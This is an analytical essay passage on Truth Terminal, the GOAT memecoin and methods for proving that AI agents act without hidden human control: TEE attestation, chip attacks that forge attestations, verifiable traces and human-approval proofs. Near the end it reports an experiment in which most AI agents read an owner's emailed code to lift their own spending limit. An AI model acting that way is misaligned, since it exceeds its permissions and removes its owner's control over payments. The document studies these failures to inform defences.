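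According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the money went to Ayrey's wallet. Ettinger couldn't tell whether the bot had any way of using it, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*, a weaker source, reports that the bot wanted to buy a yacht and asked whether there was a cheaper one when Ayrey explained that $50,000 wouldn't be enough.

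By Ayrey's account, Andreessen first checked in private whether the bot was autonomous. It isn't clear what such a check could have established. If he messaged the account, the same model would have replied through the same software, and Ayrey could have selected the answer. If he messaged Ayrey, he would have had only Ayrey's word. A long exchange could have shown him that a language model was writing the replies, since their speed and strange style would be tiresome for a person to fake, but not whether someone was choosing among them.

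Ayrey said in the middle of the same month that there was no unsupervised posting yet, so he very probably approved the posts in which the bot asked for money, including the one that asked for money for him. He may have let that one through because it was funny, and the model may have proposed the stipend in every draft. But he stood to gain from the request and had a say in which answer Andreessen saw, and a donor who wanted to know whether the bot was acting alone needed to know both facts.

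*Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the October 22 page for an episode of their podcast, called Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot" that produced its content "independently". Ayrey had said in public three months earlier that he was filtering that content.

### Who was walking whom

Ayrey does not accept that choosing the posts made him the author of the bot's conduct. He compares the relationship to a dog walk in which the dog is walking him. He told CIP that the model had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" to act on its behalf, and that "our memes have us" rather than the other way round.

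There is good reason to think that Truth Terminal's behavior came from several sources, not from Ayrey alone. Ayrey didn't think of the goatse religion, and the bot's personality was an accident. After it emerged, he opened an account for the bot, passed on its requests and later set up a foundation to manage its affairs. Lazar described him as the bot's "proxy agent", who acted for it after consulting it. Other people also supplied the bot with material. It picked up the spelling of the people it read, and according to Dodge it once posted about a token because a stranger had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Mitew (2025) argues in the conference paper *Eldritch Technics* that the bot's apparent autonomy is an effect of relations among its creator, the training data, other AI models, users and hardware, so it makes little sense to look for that autonomy inside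 any one of them.

Mitew's description of how the posts came about seems right, but it is much less useful for deciding who is responsible for a particular post. Even when an act depends on relations among many participants, we can still identify who carried it out. By Ayrey's own account, the bot can't post unless he acts, so although it may choose what to say, he decides whether anything is posted. Mitew also credits the bot with "resistance to containment protocols" but names no occasion on which it resisted anything.

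The AI entrepreneur Fabian Stelzer focuses instead on the audience, who he thinks are suspending disbelief, as they would at a play. Unlike Ayrey's version, this explains why his admissions did the bot so little harm. It kept gaining followers after he said in July that he filtered it. People who enjoy treating the bot as a trapped, foul-mouthed machine don't need it to be one. Andreessen's "FREE @truth_terminal" makes sense as a line from someone joining in, as does Lazar's description of the affair as somewhere between performance art, "gonzo AI alignment research", and a pump-and-dump investment scheme.

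Some of Truth Terminal's audience held GOAT, a memecoin that the bot's posts had helped to make valuable. When the bot misspelled "groups", holders sold in a hurry because they thought a human had typed the post. They would not have been so alarmed if they had seen the account as a performance with a person behind it.

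## October 2024 to 2025: the GOAT token and who controlled Truth Terminal's wallet

GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus, is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that starts as a joke and whose price depends on how much attention the joke gets. In October 2024 its market value rose from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of millions in under two weeks, and the value of a wallet that people called Truth Terminal's passed a million dollars. A person made the coin, other people gave the bot its tokens, and Ayrey controlled the wallet, though the bot's posts helped push up the price. Many people retold this as the story of an AI that invented a coin and made a fortune.

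### How the coin took off

Truth Terminal had been posting about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and promising to keep writing about it until it existed. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, someone launched a coin of that name on October 10 on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create one in a few clicks. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the creator only as an anonymous user of the site.

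Lazar traced how GOAT reached Truth Terminal. X was full of automated accounts that looked for popular memes and advertised coins named after them. Someone had already launched a coin in honor of another AI account, Fi, and it flopped. But Fi had an exchange with Truth Terminal, and an X user then invited Truth Terminal to post an address where people could send it GOAT. Truth Terminal replied with one.

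Squiffs reported that traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about it. The bot eventually posted an endorsement calling the coin "a funny meme that has people excited". The BBC reported a year later that Ayrey had asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, and then approved the post.

Whether asking several times was a serious check depends on what Ayrey did with the answers. Suppose the model had a 30 percent chance of saying yes each time. If he asked three times and required three yeses, the endorsement had about a 3 percent chance of going out. If he asked up to three times and stopped at the first yes, it had about a 66 percent chance. Even a steady yes would have been weak evidence that the model had a view of its own, because it was reading messages from people who wanted it to say yes. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin.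 Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", but the outlet's timeline a few days later pointed out that Ayrey approved the posts.

Holders sent the bot more tokens to show their appreciation, and the price kept rising.

| When | GOAT's price or market value | Truth Terminal's wallet | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | $4,000 in all | | Squiffs |
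| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million in all | | Squiffs |
| Mid-October | $150 million in all | About $300,000 | Know Your Meme |
| The Wednesday after the story went viral | Over $250 million in all | Just under $500,000 | Ettinger |
| October 20 | $0.52 a token | About $1 million | Lazar |
| By October 25 | $0.85 a token, almost $900 million in all | About $1.6 million | Lazar |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion in all | | Dodge |

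The $1.6 million is the 1.93 million GOAT that Lazar counted in the wallet, multiplied by the price. Know Your Meme gives $150 million as the coin's peak, but that was only its value when the story first spread.

### Why market value is not money earned

A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. GOAT had about a billion coins, so each one-cent rise in price added about $10 million to its market value, even if people had traded only a few thousand dollars' worth.

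Many coins of this kind trade against a pool. A program holds a stock of the coin and a stock of ordinary money or another cryptocurrency, and sets the price so that the product of the two stocks stays the same after each trade. Ignoring fees, someone who sells $\Delta$ coins to a pool that holds $T$ coins and $D$ dollars receives

$$D \cdot \frac{\Delta}{T + \Delta}$$

As an invented example, suppose the pool holds 20 million GOAT and $10 million. The price is then 50 cents, and the market value of all billion tokens is $500 million. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million tokens would be worth $965,000 at that price but would sell for about $880,000. If everyone outside the pool sold at once, with no new buyers, the owners of the other 980 million tokens would get $9.8 million in total, because the pool held only $10 million.

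The wallet's million dollars was much closer to real money than the coin's market value of hundreds of millions. Lazar thought that by October 25 enough people were trading GOAT for the bot to sell a good part of its holdings without moving the price much. Even then, the money would have come from later buyers of a coin that produces nothing. Neither the bot nor Ayrey ever had the $150 million or the $900 million, since their two wallets together held only about 0.3 percent of the tokens.

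### The viral version and what happened

The version that spread furthest came from the X account AISafetyMemes, which Ettinger quotes. The account said Andreessen had sent money to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and that three months later the agent had spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Arkham (2024), a blockchain analytics firm, published a picture of the bot's reply under a caption about the bot "creating a wallet". In a podcast episode translated in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), Andreessen credited the coin's entire value, then $300 million, to an AI bot's marketing.

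In a fuller and more careful account, Andreessen said that somebody he didn't know had made the coin, and that sending the bot $50,000 had really meant sending it to Ayrey. He also said that the model had first written as if it had a Bitcoin wallet when it didn't, and that Ayrey then set one up to match.

The Solana wallet, which received the GOAT, probably had a similar history. Truth Terminal's software let the model write posts, so it could post the address of a wallet it hadn't created. Ettinger reported that, the weekend before the story spread, Ayrey had said he was going to add a connection that would let the bot see its wallet balance and act on it. Until he did, the model could learn the balance only from other people's posts and couldn't spend the money.

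A skeptic on X, whom Ettinger also quotes, pointed out that the wallet's $300,000 came from people sending it free memecoins, not from trading with Andreessen's grant. The senders often wanted the publicity a coin got from being in a famous bot's wallet, so the tokens were partly an advertising fee. That is income of a sort, but Ayrey controlled the account that received it and approved the posts it paid for.

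Ayrey confirmed this in the statement that ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reported. He said that he managed the bot's wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and wouldn't change its holdings until there was a transparent way of making decisions about them. He also said he held 1.25 million GOAT of his own. People had given him the tokens, and he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He said he hadn't traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for it to be fair. Lazar concluded that the many people writing messages to trick the bot into sending them its funds were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey.

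Ayrey had a conflict of interest despite his restraint about trading. At 85 cents each, his own tokens were worth over $1 million on paper, and he was approving posts that could move the price. He may not have held any GOAT when he approved the endorsement, since the tokens were gifts and may have come later.

It is also uncertain whether Ayrey had any part in the launch. Lazar noted that Ayrey had signaled in August that he planned to do something like it, and Ettinger wrote that the makers were "supposedly" unaffiliated with him. But his known holdings were small, which counts against the suspicion, because people who launch a coin to get rich usually keep a lot of it. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders had about 10 percent of GOAT between them, which it considered fairly egalitarian.

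Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* was harsher. It accused Ayrey of keeping his own decisions quiet while he and Andreessen encouraged people to celebrate trades that no AI had made. Protos was right about the trades and the wallet, but Ayrey had said publicly in July that he filtered the bot's posts. The article's criticism fits ai16z better. This fund, named in parody of Andreessen's firm, was advertised as managed by an AI, but a person known as Shaw had created it and owned it. Within weeks of GOAT's rise, investors briefly valued ai16z at about $96 million, and by the next day its assets had fallen to $37 million.

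Research papers have repeated a milder form of the story. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites Truth Terminal as the most famous agent of its kind in use and says it received a wallet containing GOAT and raised the value to over $1 million by promotion. Ettinger reported that the price did jump when the bot posted about the coin, and without its posts there would have been no Goatseus Maximus to name a coin after. But the paper's description omits the man who approved the promotion and the traders who asked for it.

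Ayrey described the affair as "a study in memetic contagion and the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation". The two copies of Claude had talked to each other unsupervised, but someone supervised Truth Terminal's account, which spread the idea to people with money.

### The website

According to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, Ayrey also said that Truth Terminal had created a website for GOAT and co-registered its domain name. Protos reported that the bot had done neither. The bot had allegedly tried to register the name with the domain registrar GoDaddy, but the attempt relied on Ayrey's two-factor login, which took human help to set up, and a person had to resolve a technical fault with GoDaddy afterward. Before the fault was fixed, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors.

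Protos doesn't explain how it knows who took which steps. The model may well have proposed the site, suggested the name, or even written some of the commands, and "co-registered" implies that it had a partner. But the login was Ayrey's, so at most the bot started a purchase that he had made possible and someone else had to finish.

### "Grouops"

On October 20, the day its wallet passed $1 million, the bot misspelled "groups" in a post about meditating monks who had seen images of goatse. One user wrote, "I've never seen an AI make a typo." Another called it a human error. Dozens more made similar comments, and holders began to sell.

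The Defiant reported that GOAT fell nearly 60 percent to $0.21 on October 21, then recovered to $0.39. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'*, reported that it halved from $0.40 to $0.20 and recovered to $0.33. The lows are nearly the same, so the accounts differ mainly on the starting price. A drop of almost 60 percent to $0.21 must have started near $0.52, which is the first peak in Lazar's account. The Defiant put the loss in market value at more than $150 million, but if its percentage is right, the loss was about twice that.

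Ayrey attributed Truth Terminal's misspellings to the tweets it had read. He said a language model is a kind of simulator that tries to predict what comes next in a long string of text, and that Truth Terminal would start to model the tweets it had seen in a session. This is a good explanation, because a model that has just read two hundred sloppy posts will tend to produce another as the likeliest continuation. A model can also learn typing errors from the human-written text it was trained on. "Grouops" therefore doesn't show that a person typed the post, even though it looks like a slip of the finger, with O next to P on a keyboard.

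The traders assumed that models never misspell words, which would make one typo proof that a person typed the post. If models sometimes do, a typo is only evidence, and its strength depends on how often people and models each make one. Suppose a person misspells something in 5 percent of posts and the model in 2 percent. A typo then multiplies the odds that a person typed the post by 2.5. A trader who had put the chance that Ayrey typed any given post at 10 percent should have raised it to about 22 percent for the misspelled one, which is a weak reason to sell the coin.

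The whole feed would have been better evidence, at least against the theory that Ayrey was secretly typing all of it. At the same invented rates, a feed with one typo in a hundred posts is nearly nine times as likely to have come from the model as from a person, who would normally have made about five. The feed would be little help against the suspicion that Ayrey typed only a few posts that mattered to the price. A person who shared the traders' belief about typos and wanted to pass for a machine would also have used a spell-checker.

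The typo could at best have helped to identify who wrote the post. It was not evidence of who chose it, and Ayrey had already said that he did. Some traders may have understood this and sold anyway, because a coin whose price depends on attention will fall if enough other people think the bot is fake. The drop in price shows how much holders valued the belief that a machine wrote the posts, but it isn't evidence of whether that belief was true.

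### The takeover of Ayrey's account

Nine days after the typo, on October 29, someone took over Ayrey's own X account, held it for several days and used it to promote six scam coins. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, put the takings at $2.178 million in *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (2024). Protos dated the takeover to October 28 and mentioned one scam that attracted $400,000. The dates may differ only because Ayrey lives in New Zealand, many hours ahead of America, and the smaller sum may be an early count.

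Some people suspected that Ayrey still controlled his account and was running the scams himself. Protos reported the suspicion and attributed it to the many dubious statements already made about the bot. The suspicion had some logic, since many of his followers were now eager to buy any coin he mentioned, and a supposed hack would have let him profit from them without being blamed.

ZachXBT's evidence makes this unlikely. In August, somebody hijacked McDonald's Instagram account to promote a coin called GRIMACE and took in over $690,000. ZachXBT traced that money through a casino and into coins that scammers promoted from the hijacked accounts of the actor Dean Norris and the singer Usher. Some of it ended up at one casino deposit address. On October 15, the same address received money from a scam run through the X account of Japan's Enoshima Aquarium, and on October 30 it received 169 SOL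 (Solana's currency) from an address involved in the Ayrey scams. Online casinos commonly give each customer a separate deposit address, so the payments probably went to one gambler's account.

Ayrey could have staged the takeover of his account only by working with whoever had robbed McDonald's followers in August, before GOAT existed. He could still have handed over his password for a share of the money, and payment records can't rule that out. But the gang had been hijacking well-known accounts for months and had an obvious reason to hijack his.

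ZachXBT went on to accuse a former professional Fortnite player known as Serpent, as Qureshi reported in November 2024 in *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug-Pulls*. ZachXBT could not have identified Serpent from the payments alone, and relied largely on recordings of Serpent sharing a screen while gambling, which showed deposit and withdrawal addresses.

### What the blockchain records

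Solana's blockchain is a public ledger, so anyone can look up an address and see its incoming and outgoing transfers, when they happened, and which other addresses were involved. Each outgoing transfer carries a digital signature that only someone with the address's secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The ledger is therefore very good evidence that a transfer happened and was authorized with that key.

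This settles several of the disputes about GOAT. Outsiders could see that tokens had arrived in Truth Terminal's wallet without a matching payment, which supports Ayrey's claim that they were gifts. Anyone who knew Ayrey's address could compare when he first received GOAT with when the bot endorsed it, to find out whether he had a stake when he approved the endorsement. They could also check his claim that he hadn't traded, but only for the addresses he had disclosed.

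They could not check the addresses he hadn't disclosed, if there were any. One person can open any number of wallets. Qureshi reported that the GRIMACE scammer controlled 75 percent of that coin and had split it across roughly 100 wallets. Doing this would make a coin's ownership look widely spread to someone counting the largest holders, so the reassuring figures for GOAT are weaker evidence than they seem.

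The ledger also doesn't record who made a decision. Andreessen told a story about the grant in which the bot, frustrated that it couldn't make pictures, bargained with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 of its $50,000 to build it an image generator. If the $1,000 did move from the bot's wallet to Ayrey's, the model may have proposed the deal and Ayrey agreed to it, he may have wanted to build the tool anyway and paid himself for his time, or a program he had written may have carried out the model's payment commands without asking him. The transaction's signature would be equally valid in all three cases, and Ayrey would have had access to the keys to both wallets.

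*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, not just on fixed rules. Execution autonomy, which is closer to what blockchain developers mean by the word, is a program's ability to keep running without anyone being able to interfere. The survey argues that today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off, and that giving an agent a wallet increases neither. Truth Terminal had even less execution autonomy than that, because Ayrey could stop it from spending by doing nothing, without having to turn anything off.

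### From Ayrey's wallet to a foundation

People kept sending tokens to the wallet. Around the start of 2025, CryptoRank valued it at $43 million and counted more than 500 kinds of token in it. Most of that value wasn't in GOAT, because 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth only about $2.5 million even at the coin's highest reported value. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported the change. Fartcoin, which also came out of the bot's posts, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January.

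The $43 million was also an unrealized value, and a less reliable one than October's $1 million. CryptoRank noted that selling many of the tokens would have more or less ended the projects that issued them. When some were sold from the wallet, the site took this as a sign that even AI agents might not hold their tokens for the long term, but added that people control the wallets of all such agents.

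In January 2025 Ayrey set up the legal entity he had promised. Dodge described it as a foundation that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, and the BBC later identified it as the Truth Collective. A foundation can restrain a handler in ways that a promise on X can't, because custodians can have legal duties and several people may have to agree before money moves. People still take part in the decisions, though, and have the awkward job of interpreting the bot's output to act on its behalf.

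Dodge reported that Truth Terminal had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, and presented this as a sign of the model's new generosity. But Ayrey had trained the model on his own conversations and chose which of its drafts the public saw, and a custodian who took the offer as an instruction would be giving the money to him.

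## October 2024 onward: attempts to prove that no person is interfering

GOAT's holders sold in a panic over one misspelled word partly because they had no better way to check who had written the post. Later that month, on October 30, 2024, two groups launched an AI account on X called TEE_HEE and published a method for checking that nobody was running it by hand. The groups were Nous Research, which develops AI models, and the Teleport team at Flashbots, an organization that builds software for cryptocurrency trading.

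Nous Research objected that Truth Terminal's followers had only the word of its handler, Ayrey, that he wasn't interfering. It allowed that he might be passing on the bot's output faithfully, but he also held the account and the wallet's key, so outsiders couldn't tell his acts from the bot's. Nous called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess machine with a man inside. It described a handler pasting the bot's text into X. Truth Terminal worked slightly differently, since Ayrey approved commands that software then carried out, but the objection applies equally to approvals.

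The makers of TEE_HEE set it up so that no person would see the password. A promise not to interfere wouldn't have helped, because a person who has seen a password can't prove that they have forgotten it.

### A password that nobody knew

"TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine. The machine's owner can start or stop a program there but can't read its data or alter it while it runs. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and secret keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". TEE_HEE used TDX, Intel's version for servers.

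The program in the sealed area generated a new password for the X account, another for the email address behind it, and the secret key to an Ethereum wallet. The X account was harder to secure than the wallet because the program also had to close all the other ways in, such as a password reset, a connected app or a phone that was still logged in.

Remote attestation let strangers check that this had happened. The chip signs a certificate that identifies the program running inside its sealed area. TEE_HEE's certificate had four important parts.

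| Part of the certificate | What a stranger could check with it |
| --- | --- |
| A hash of the software and its launch settings | Whether the machine was running the published code |
| The name of the X account, supplied by the program | Which account the program had taken over |
| The hardware configuration | Whether the chip's basic software was a version known to be secure |
| A chain of signatures leading to Intel's public key | Whether a genuine Intel chip had produced the certificate |

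A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Anyone could download the published code, calculate its hash and compare the two hashes. The program produced the certificate immediately after resetting the password, so a certificate naming the account was evidence that the takeover was complete.

Somebody still had to read the code, because the chip would also have certified a published program containing a back door that let its makers post, and the hashes would have matched. Nous Research's post has "TODO" where the location of the certificate and the packaged program should be, although a line near the end links to the measurements. The omission probably discouraged people from trying the comparison.

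### How TEE_HEE does on the five questions

The certificate is most useful for establishing who carried out the action. While only the program had the password, every post on the account came from it. Truth Terminal's followers never had this assurance.

Sealing the agent also helps to show who chose among the drafts, because anyone could read the code to find out whether the program asked the model for one draft or twenty, and how it picked. But the makers could have done their choosing before the launch, by trying fifty sets of instructions, or by sealing ten agents under ten names and publicizing only the liveliest. That agent's certificate would still have been valid. Picking one agent from ten counts for at most 3.3 bits on the scale used earlier for Truth Terminal, and the makers could make that choice only once, whereas Ayrey could choose again for every post.

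The makers set the aim and picked the model, the instructions and the schedule of one post every 30 minutes. Publishing those choices let people inspect them, but the makers had still made them. Remote attestation is evidence about interference, not about how much the software decides, so a sealed program that posted the time every half hour could earn the same kind of certificate.

The certificate is weaker evidence of who wrote the agent's words. The model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Nous Research said openly that they were trusting OpenRouter to do this faithfully. There is no sign that it didn't, but anyone able to alter the replies on their way back could have changed what the agent said, even though its program was sealed.

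The makers could also have influenced the agent without breaking any seal. Its login allowed it to read posts and private messages. If its program did so, one of the makers, or any stranger who had read the code, could have written to it from an ordinary account with a very good idea of what would provoke a reaction.

The makers could shut down the one machine that ran the agent. Seven days after launch, the program would also print the account's password in a log they could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution, because a misbehaving bot might otherwise have kept an account that nobody could take back. But it meant that the proof lasted only a week, after which followers again had to take the makers' word that no person was interfering.

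Nous Research mentioned a simpler scheme that would not expire in this way. An agent could sign each post with a key that exists only in the sealed area, and readers could ignore any post without a valid signature. The handler could then keep the password, because their own posts would lack a valid signature.

The post ends by calling any AI without an attestation "a very sophisticated puppet". This is an overstatement, because a handler who has the password may never use it.

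TEE_HEE attracted speculators despite its proof of independence. Its first post gave its wallet address, and about two hours later somebody launched a coin called TEE. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), the coin's market value approached $50 million within six hours but had fallen to $20 million by the time of the article. The account's profile denied any link to a token, but the first address to send the agent money had bought the coin very early, and some traders suspected that this was planned. The certificate covered only the program, so it could not show whether any of the people around the agent had bought the coin.

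### Attacks on the chips

A certificate can be trusted only if the signing key inside the chip stays secret. In September and October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted such keys. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*, TEE.fail uses a device that costs under $1,000, placed between a computer's processor and its memory, to record the traffic. The attack worked on TDX, the technology that TEE_HEE had used.

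With a stolen key, an attacker can run any program and sign a certificate for a different one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses these chips, reports that the researchers showed this by forging a certificate with nonsensical contents that still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. According to the review, a software update can't fix the weakness, and the researchers also demonstrated the attack on dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE ran on. There is no evidence that anyone used this attack on TEE_HEE, whose week-long run had ended long before.

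Both chipmakers replied that they don't aim to protect against people with physical access to the machine. Intel stated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new work did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. That position is defensible for the usual customer, who rents a sealed area in a guarded data center and mostly worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring for the followers of an AI account, because the person they suspect is the handler, who may have the machine at home.

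Flashbots, which had helped build TEE_HEE, later made much the same point. Its *Mind the Gap* explains that an operator can produce a valid certificate in a basement, because the certificate identifies the code and the type of chip but not the location. Phala, the company behind dstack, said that attestation "proves what is running, but not where it runs or who can touch it".

Secret Labs, whose network also depends on sealed areas, answered that soldering equipment onto a server is effectively impossible in a data center with controlled access. The Ritual engineer largely agrees that the guards and biometric locks at the big cloud companies are a serious obstacle. But an outsider checking a certificate often can't tell whether the chip is behind those locks.

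The proposed fix is a second signature, from whoever runs the data center. Intel designed a version in which the owner of the building signs each machine's identity number, and a verifier matches that number with the one in the chip's certificate. Flashbots designed a more demanding protocol that also checks the software around the sealed area. Secret Labs, Phala and several other companies formed a group to confirm the location of one another's servers, at first by sending people to look. Even with a signature, someone could carry an approved machine out of the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the machine could keep producing valid proofs until the approval expired or the provider updated its records.

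None of this was finished when the review appeared. Intel had not released the tools for its version, and the group's public register of machines could not yet be searched. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or began doing so.

A data center's signature would still be an improvement for an AI account. Followers would have to trust a cloud company instead of the handler, and the company has little reason to fake a bot's posts.

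### VET: proof for each output

In December 2025 Grigor and colleagues proposed a method called VET, for verifiable execution traces. It attaches evidence to each output so that a stranger can check where the output came from without trusting the machine's owner. The whole agent does not need to run in a sealed area.

The handler publishes an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model, each of its tools, and the kind of proof a verifier should expect from each. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity, so swapping the model changes the identity. The agent then collects a proof for every call it makes to the model or a tool. A verifier checks each proof and checks that the calls form a single run, with each result feeding into the next step. Grigor and colleagues prove that if the separate proofs are sound, the combination is too. Roughly, if a cheat can forge any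 given proof with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of forging at least one in a run of $k$ proofs is at most $k\varepsilon$, which stays negligible.

Most agents rent their model from a company over the internet, so the hard part is proving what the company's server sent back. An ordinary encrypted connection can't prove this, because both ends share the same secret keys and the handler could make up a reply afterward and encrypt it correctly. VET mainly uses Web Proofs, which split the handler's half of the connection between the handler and a third party called a notary, so that neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the text without seeing it, which prevents the handler from changing the text later. The handler can then reveal the relevant parts and hide the rest, including passwords and private instructions.

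The alternative is to send the traffic through a sealed area of a chip that certifies it, which is faster but exposes the text if somebody breaks the chip's security. Grigor and colleagues also considered mathematical proofs of the model's entire computation. These would not require trusting the company that runs the model, but they are far too slow. One system took about 15 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a network with 61,000 weights, and modern language models have billions.

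They timed both practical methods on five models, in seconds per message:

| Model | No proof | Sealed relay | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

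Web Proofs get slower as a conversation grows because the agent resends the whole conversation each time, and the notary's work increases with its length. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically below three times, which is fair for short exchanges, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The comparison overstates the slowdown a little, since the baseline is a single short message and a 32nd message would take longer even without a proof. The delay hardly matters for an agent that posts every half hour. Grigor and colleagues' demonstration, a trading agent called VeriTrade, took 5.8 seconds to reach a decision with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds with a sealed relay. It published a proof that anyone could check with each trade.

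VET would have settled the argument over "grouops" quite neatly. If Ayrey had typed the post, he would have had no proof to go with it. It would not have settled how much he steered the bot, though, because of the way Grigor and colleagues define an authentic output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}} = \{\, m : \text{some valid run of } \mathcal{A} \text{ contains } m \text{ as an output or a tool input} \,\}$$

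An output counts as authentic if *some* run of the agent produced it. If a handler runs the agent 20 times and publishes only the draft that praises a coin, that draft has a valid proof, and so do the 19 unpublished ones. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this. They achieve authentication but leave for future work "host-independent autonomy", in which the host also can't bias the agent by holding back outputs, delaying them or manipulating the timing. A handler could also present an old proof as if it were new.

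TEE_HEE did better here because the whole loop, including whatever step picked the post, ran in the sealed area, so the handlers couldn't secretly rerun it and choose among the results. But it relied entirely on the chip. A handler who wanted to rule out both typing posts and picking among generated ones would need something like TEE_HEE's design on a machine in a data center that vouches for the machine.

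Grigor and colleagues also surveyed seven platforms on which people build and sell "autonomous" agents, and found that none offered autonomy independent of the host. On four of them, including FetchAI and SingularityNET, the operator controlled execution. ElizaOS, a toolkit widely used for cryptocurrency agents, had experimented with sealed areas but by default required users to trust the host. So anyone who bought into an agent on these platforms because it was autonomous was relying on somebody's word, roughly as GOAT's holders were.

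### Credentials for agents

Companies have a more ordinary reason to identify agents. If a program contacts a bank and claims to act for a customer, the bank needs to know whose program it is and what the customer has allowed it to do. Several standards bodies and security firms are working on credentials for this, but these may not solve the problem of faked bots.

Identity credentials for AI agents mostly would not prove that no person is interfering. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that a credential may identify a model, a particular configuration of it, one running copy, or the authority a person has delegated. A credential for a running copy shows that a trusted process is connected, but it does not guarantee what the process will do next or show who typed the text the process is sending.

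Nguyen and Husain (2026) go further than most in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. In their system, each request carries a report on the agent's model, tools and standing instructions, which the receiving organization compares with an approved list. In a simulation of eight organizations without these checks, a swapped model went unnoticed every time, and the agent followed edited instructions in 73 percent of attempts. With the checks on, the system stopped both attacks every time. However, the agent's own organization writes the approved list, so the system protects Ines's gull from other people tampering with its instructions but doesn't restrict Ines, who can approve any instructions she likes.

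Even simple credentials are far from universal. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9 percent of organizations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. With a shared key, an organization may be unable to tell from its own records which agent did something, let alone whether a person did. Nguyen and Husain checked the public code of the open-source tools they compared in October 2026 and found none that let another organization see what an agent was running. The chips are widespread, but hardly anyone uses them, or notaries, to show the public that an agent is acting alone. TEE_HEE was an experiment, and VET is a research prototype that lacks a standard format for its proofs.

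### Proving that a person did approve

Sometimes people need to prove that a person was involved. If Ines read and approved the gull's accusation, the ferry company's lawyers would like to be able to prove that she did. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a proof would require. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", and a human in the loop is a person whose approval an agent needs before it acts.

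The experiment shows why existing approvals are poor evidence. Agents were given a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Circle with a spending limit of one cent a day, then asked to pay three invoices of one cent each. Raising the limit required a code that Circle emailed to the owner, and the agents could read the owner's email. Nobody suggested raising the limit. In 20 runs per model, nine of the ten models read the code and raised the limit at least once. The other model, Claude Opus 5.5, paid what it could and reported the unpaid invoices.

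So a correct code is not evidence that a person entered it. An owner who entered it and regretted it could plausibly blame the agent. Circle has since warned customers not to give an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that better code cannot fix this as long as every message between the person and the service passes through a machine the agent controls. The agent can see everything the person is shown, and the protocol's rules determine what the person would send back to approve it. The agent can therefore work out that reply and send it while the person does nothing, and the service receives exactly what it would have received from a willing person.

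The remedy is a separate device that the agent can't control. Either the device must be able to show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person must be able to enter something that the agent can't fake. The same must hold between the device and the service. In practice, the service needs evidence that the device itself generated its signing key, and that evidence is again a form of attestation.

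That is enough only if the person is honest. Someone who wanted to blame the AI could copy the key out of the device and give it to the agent, and any later approval could then have come from either of them. The strong version of the method requires a key that not even its owner can extract. TEE_HEE had used the same technique for the opposite purpose, hiding a password from people so that only a program could post.

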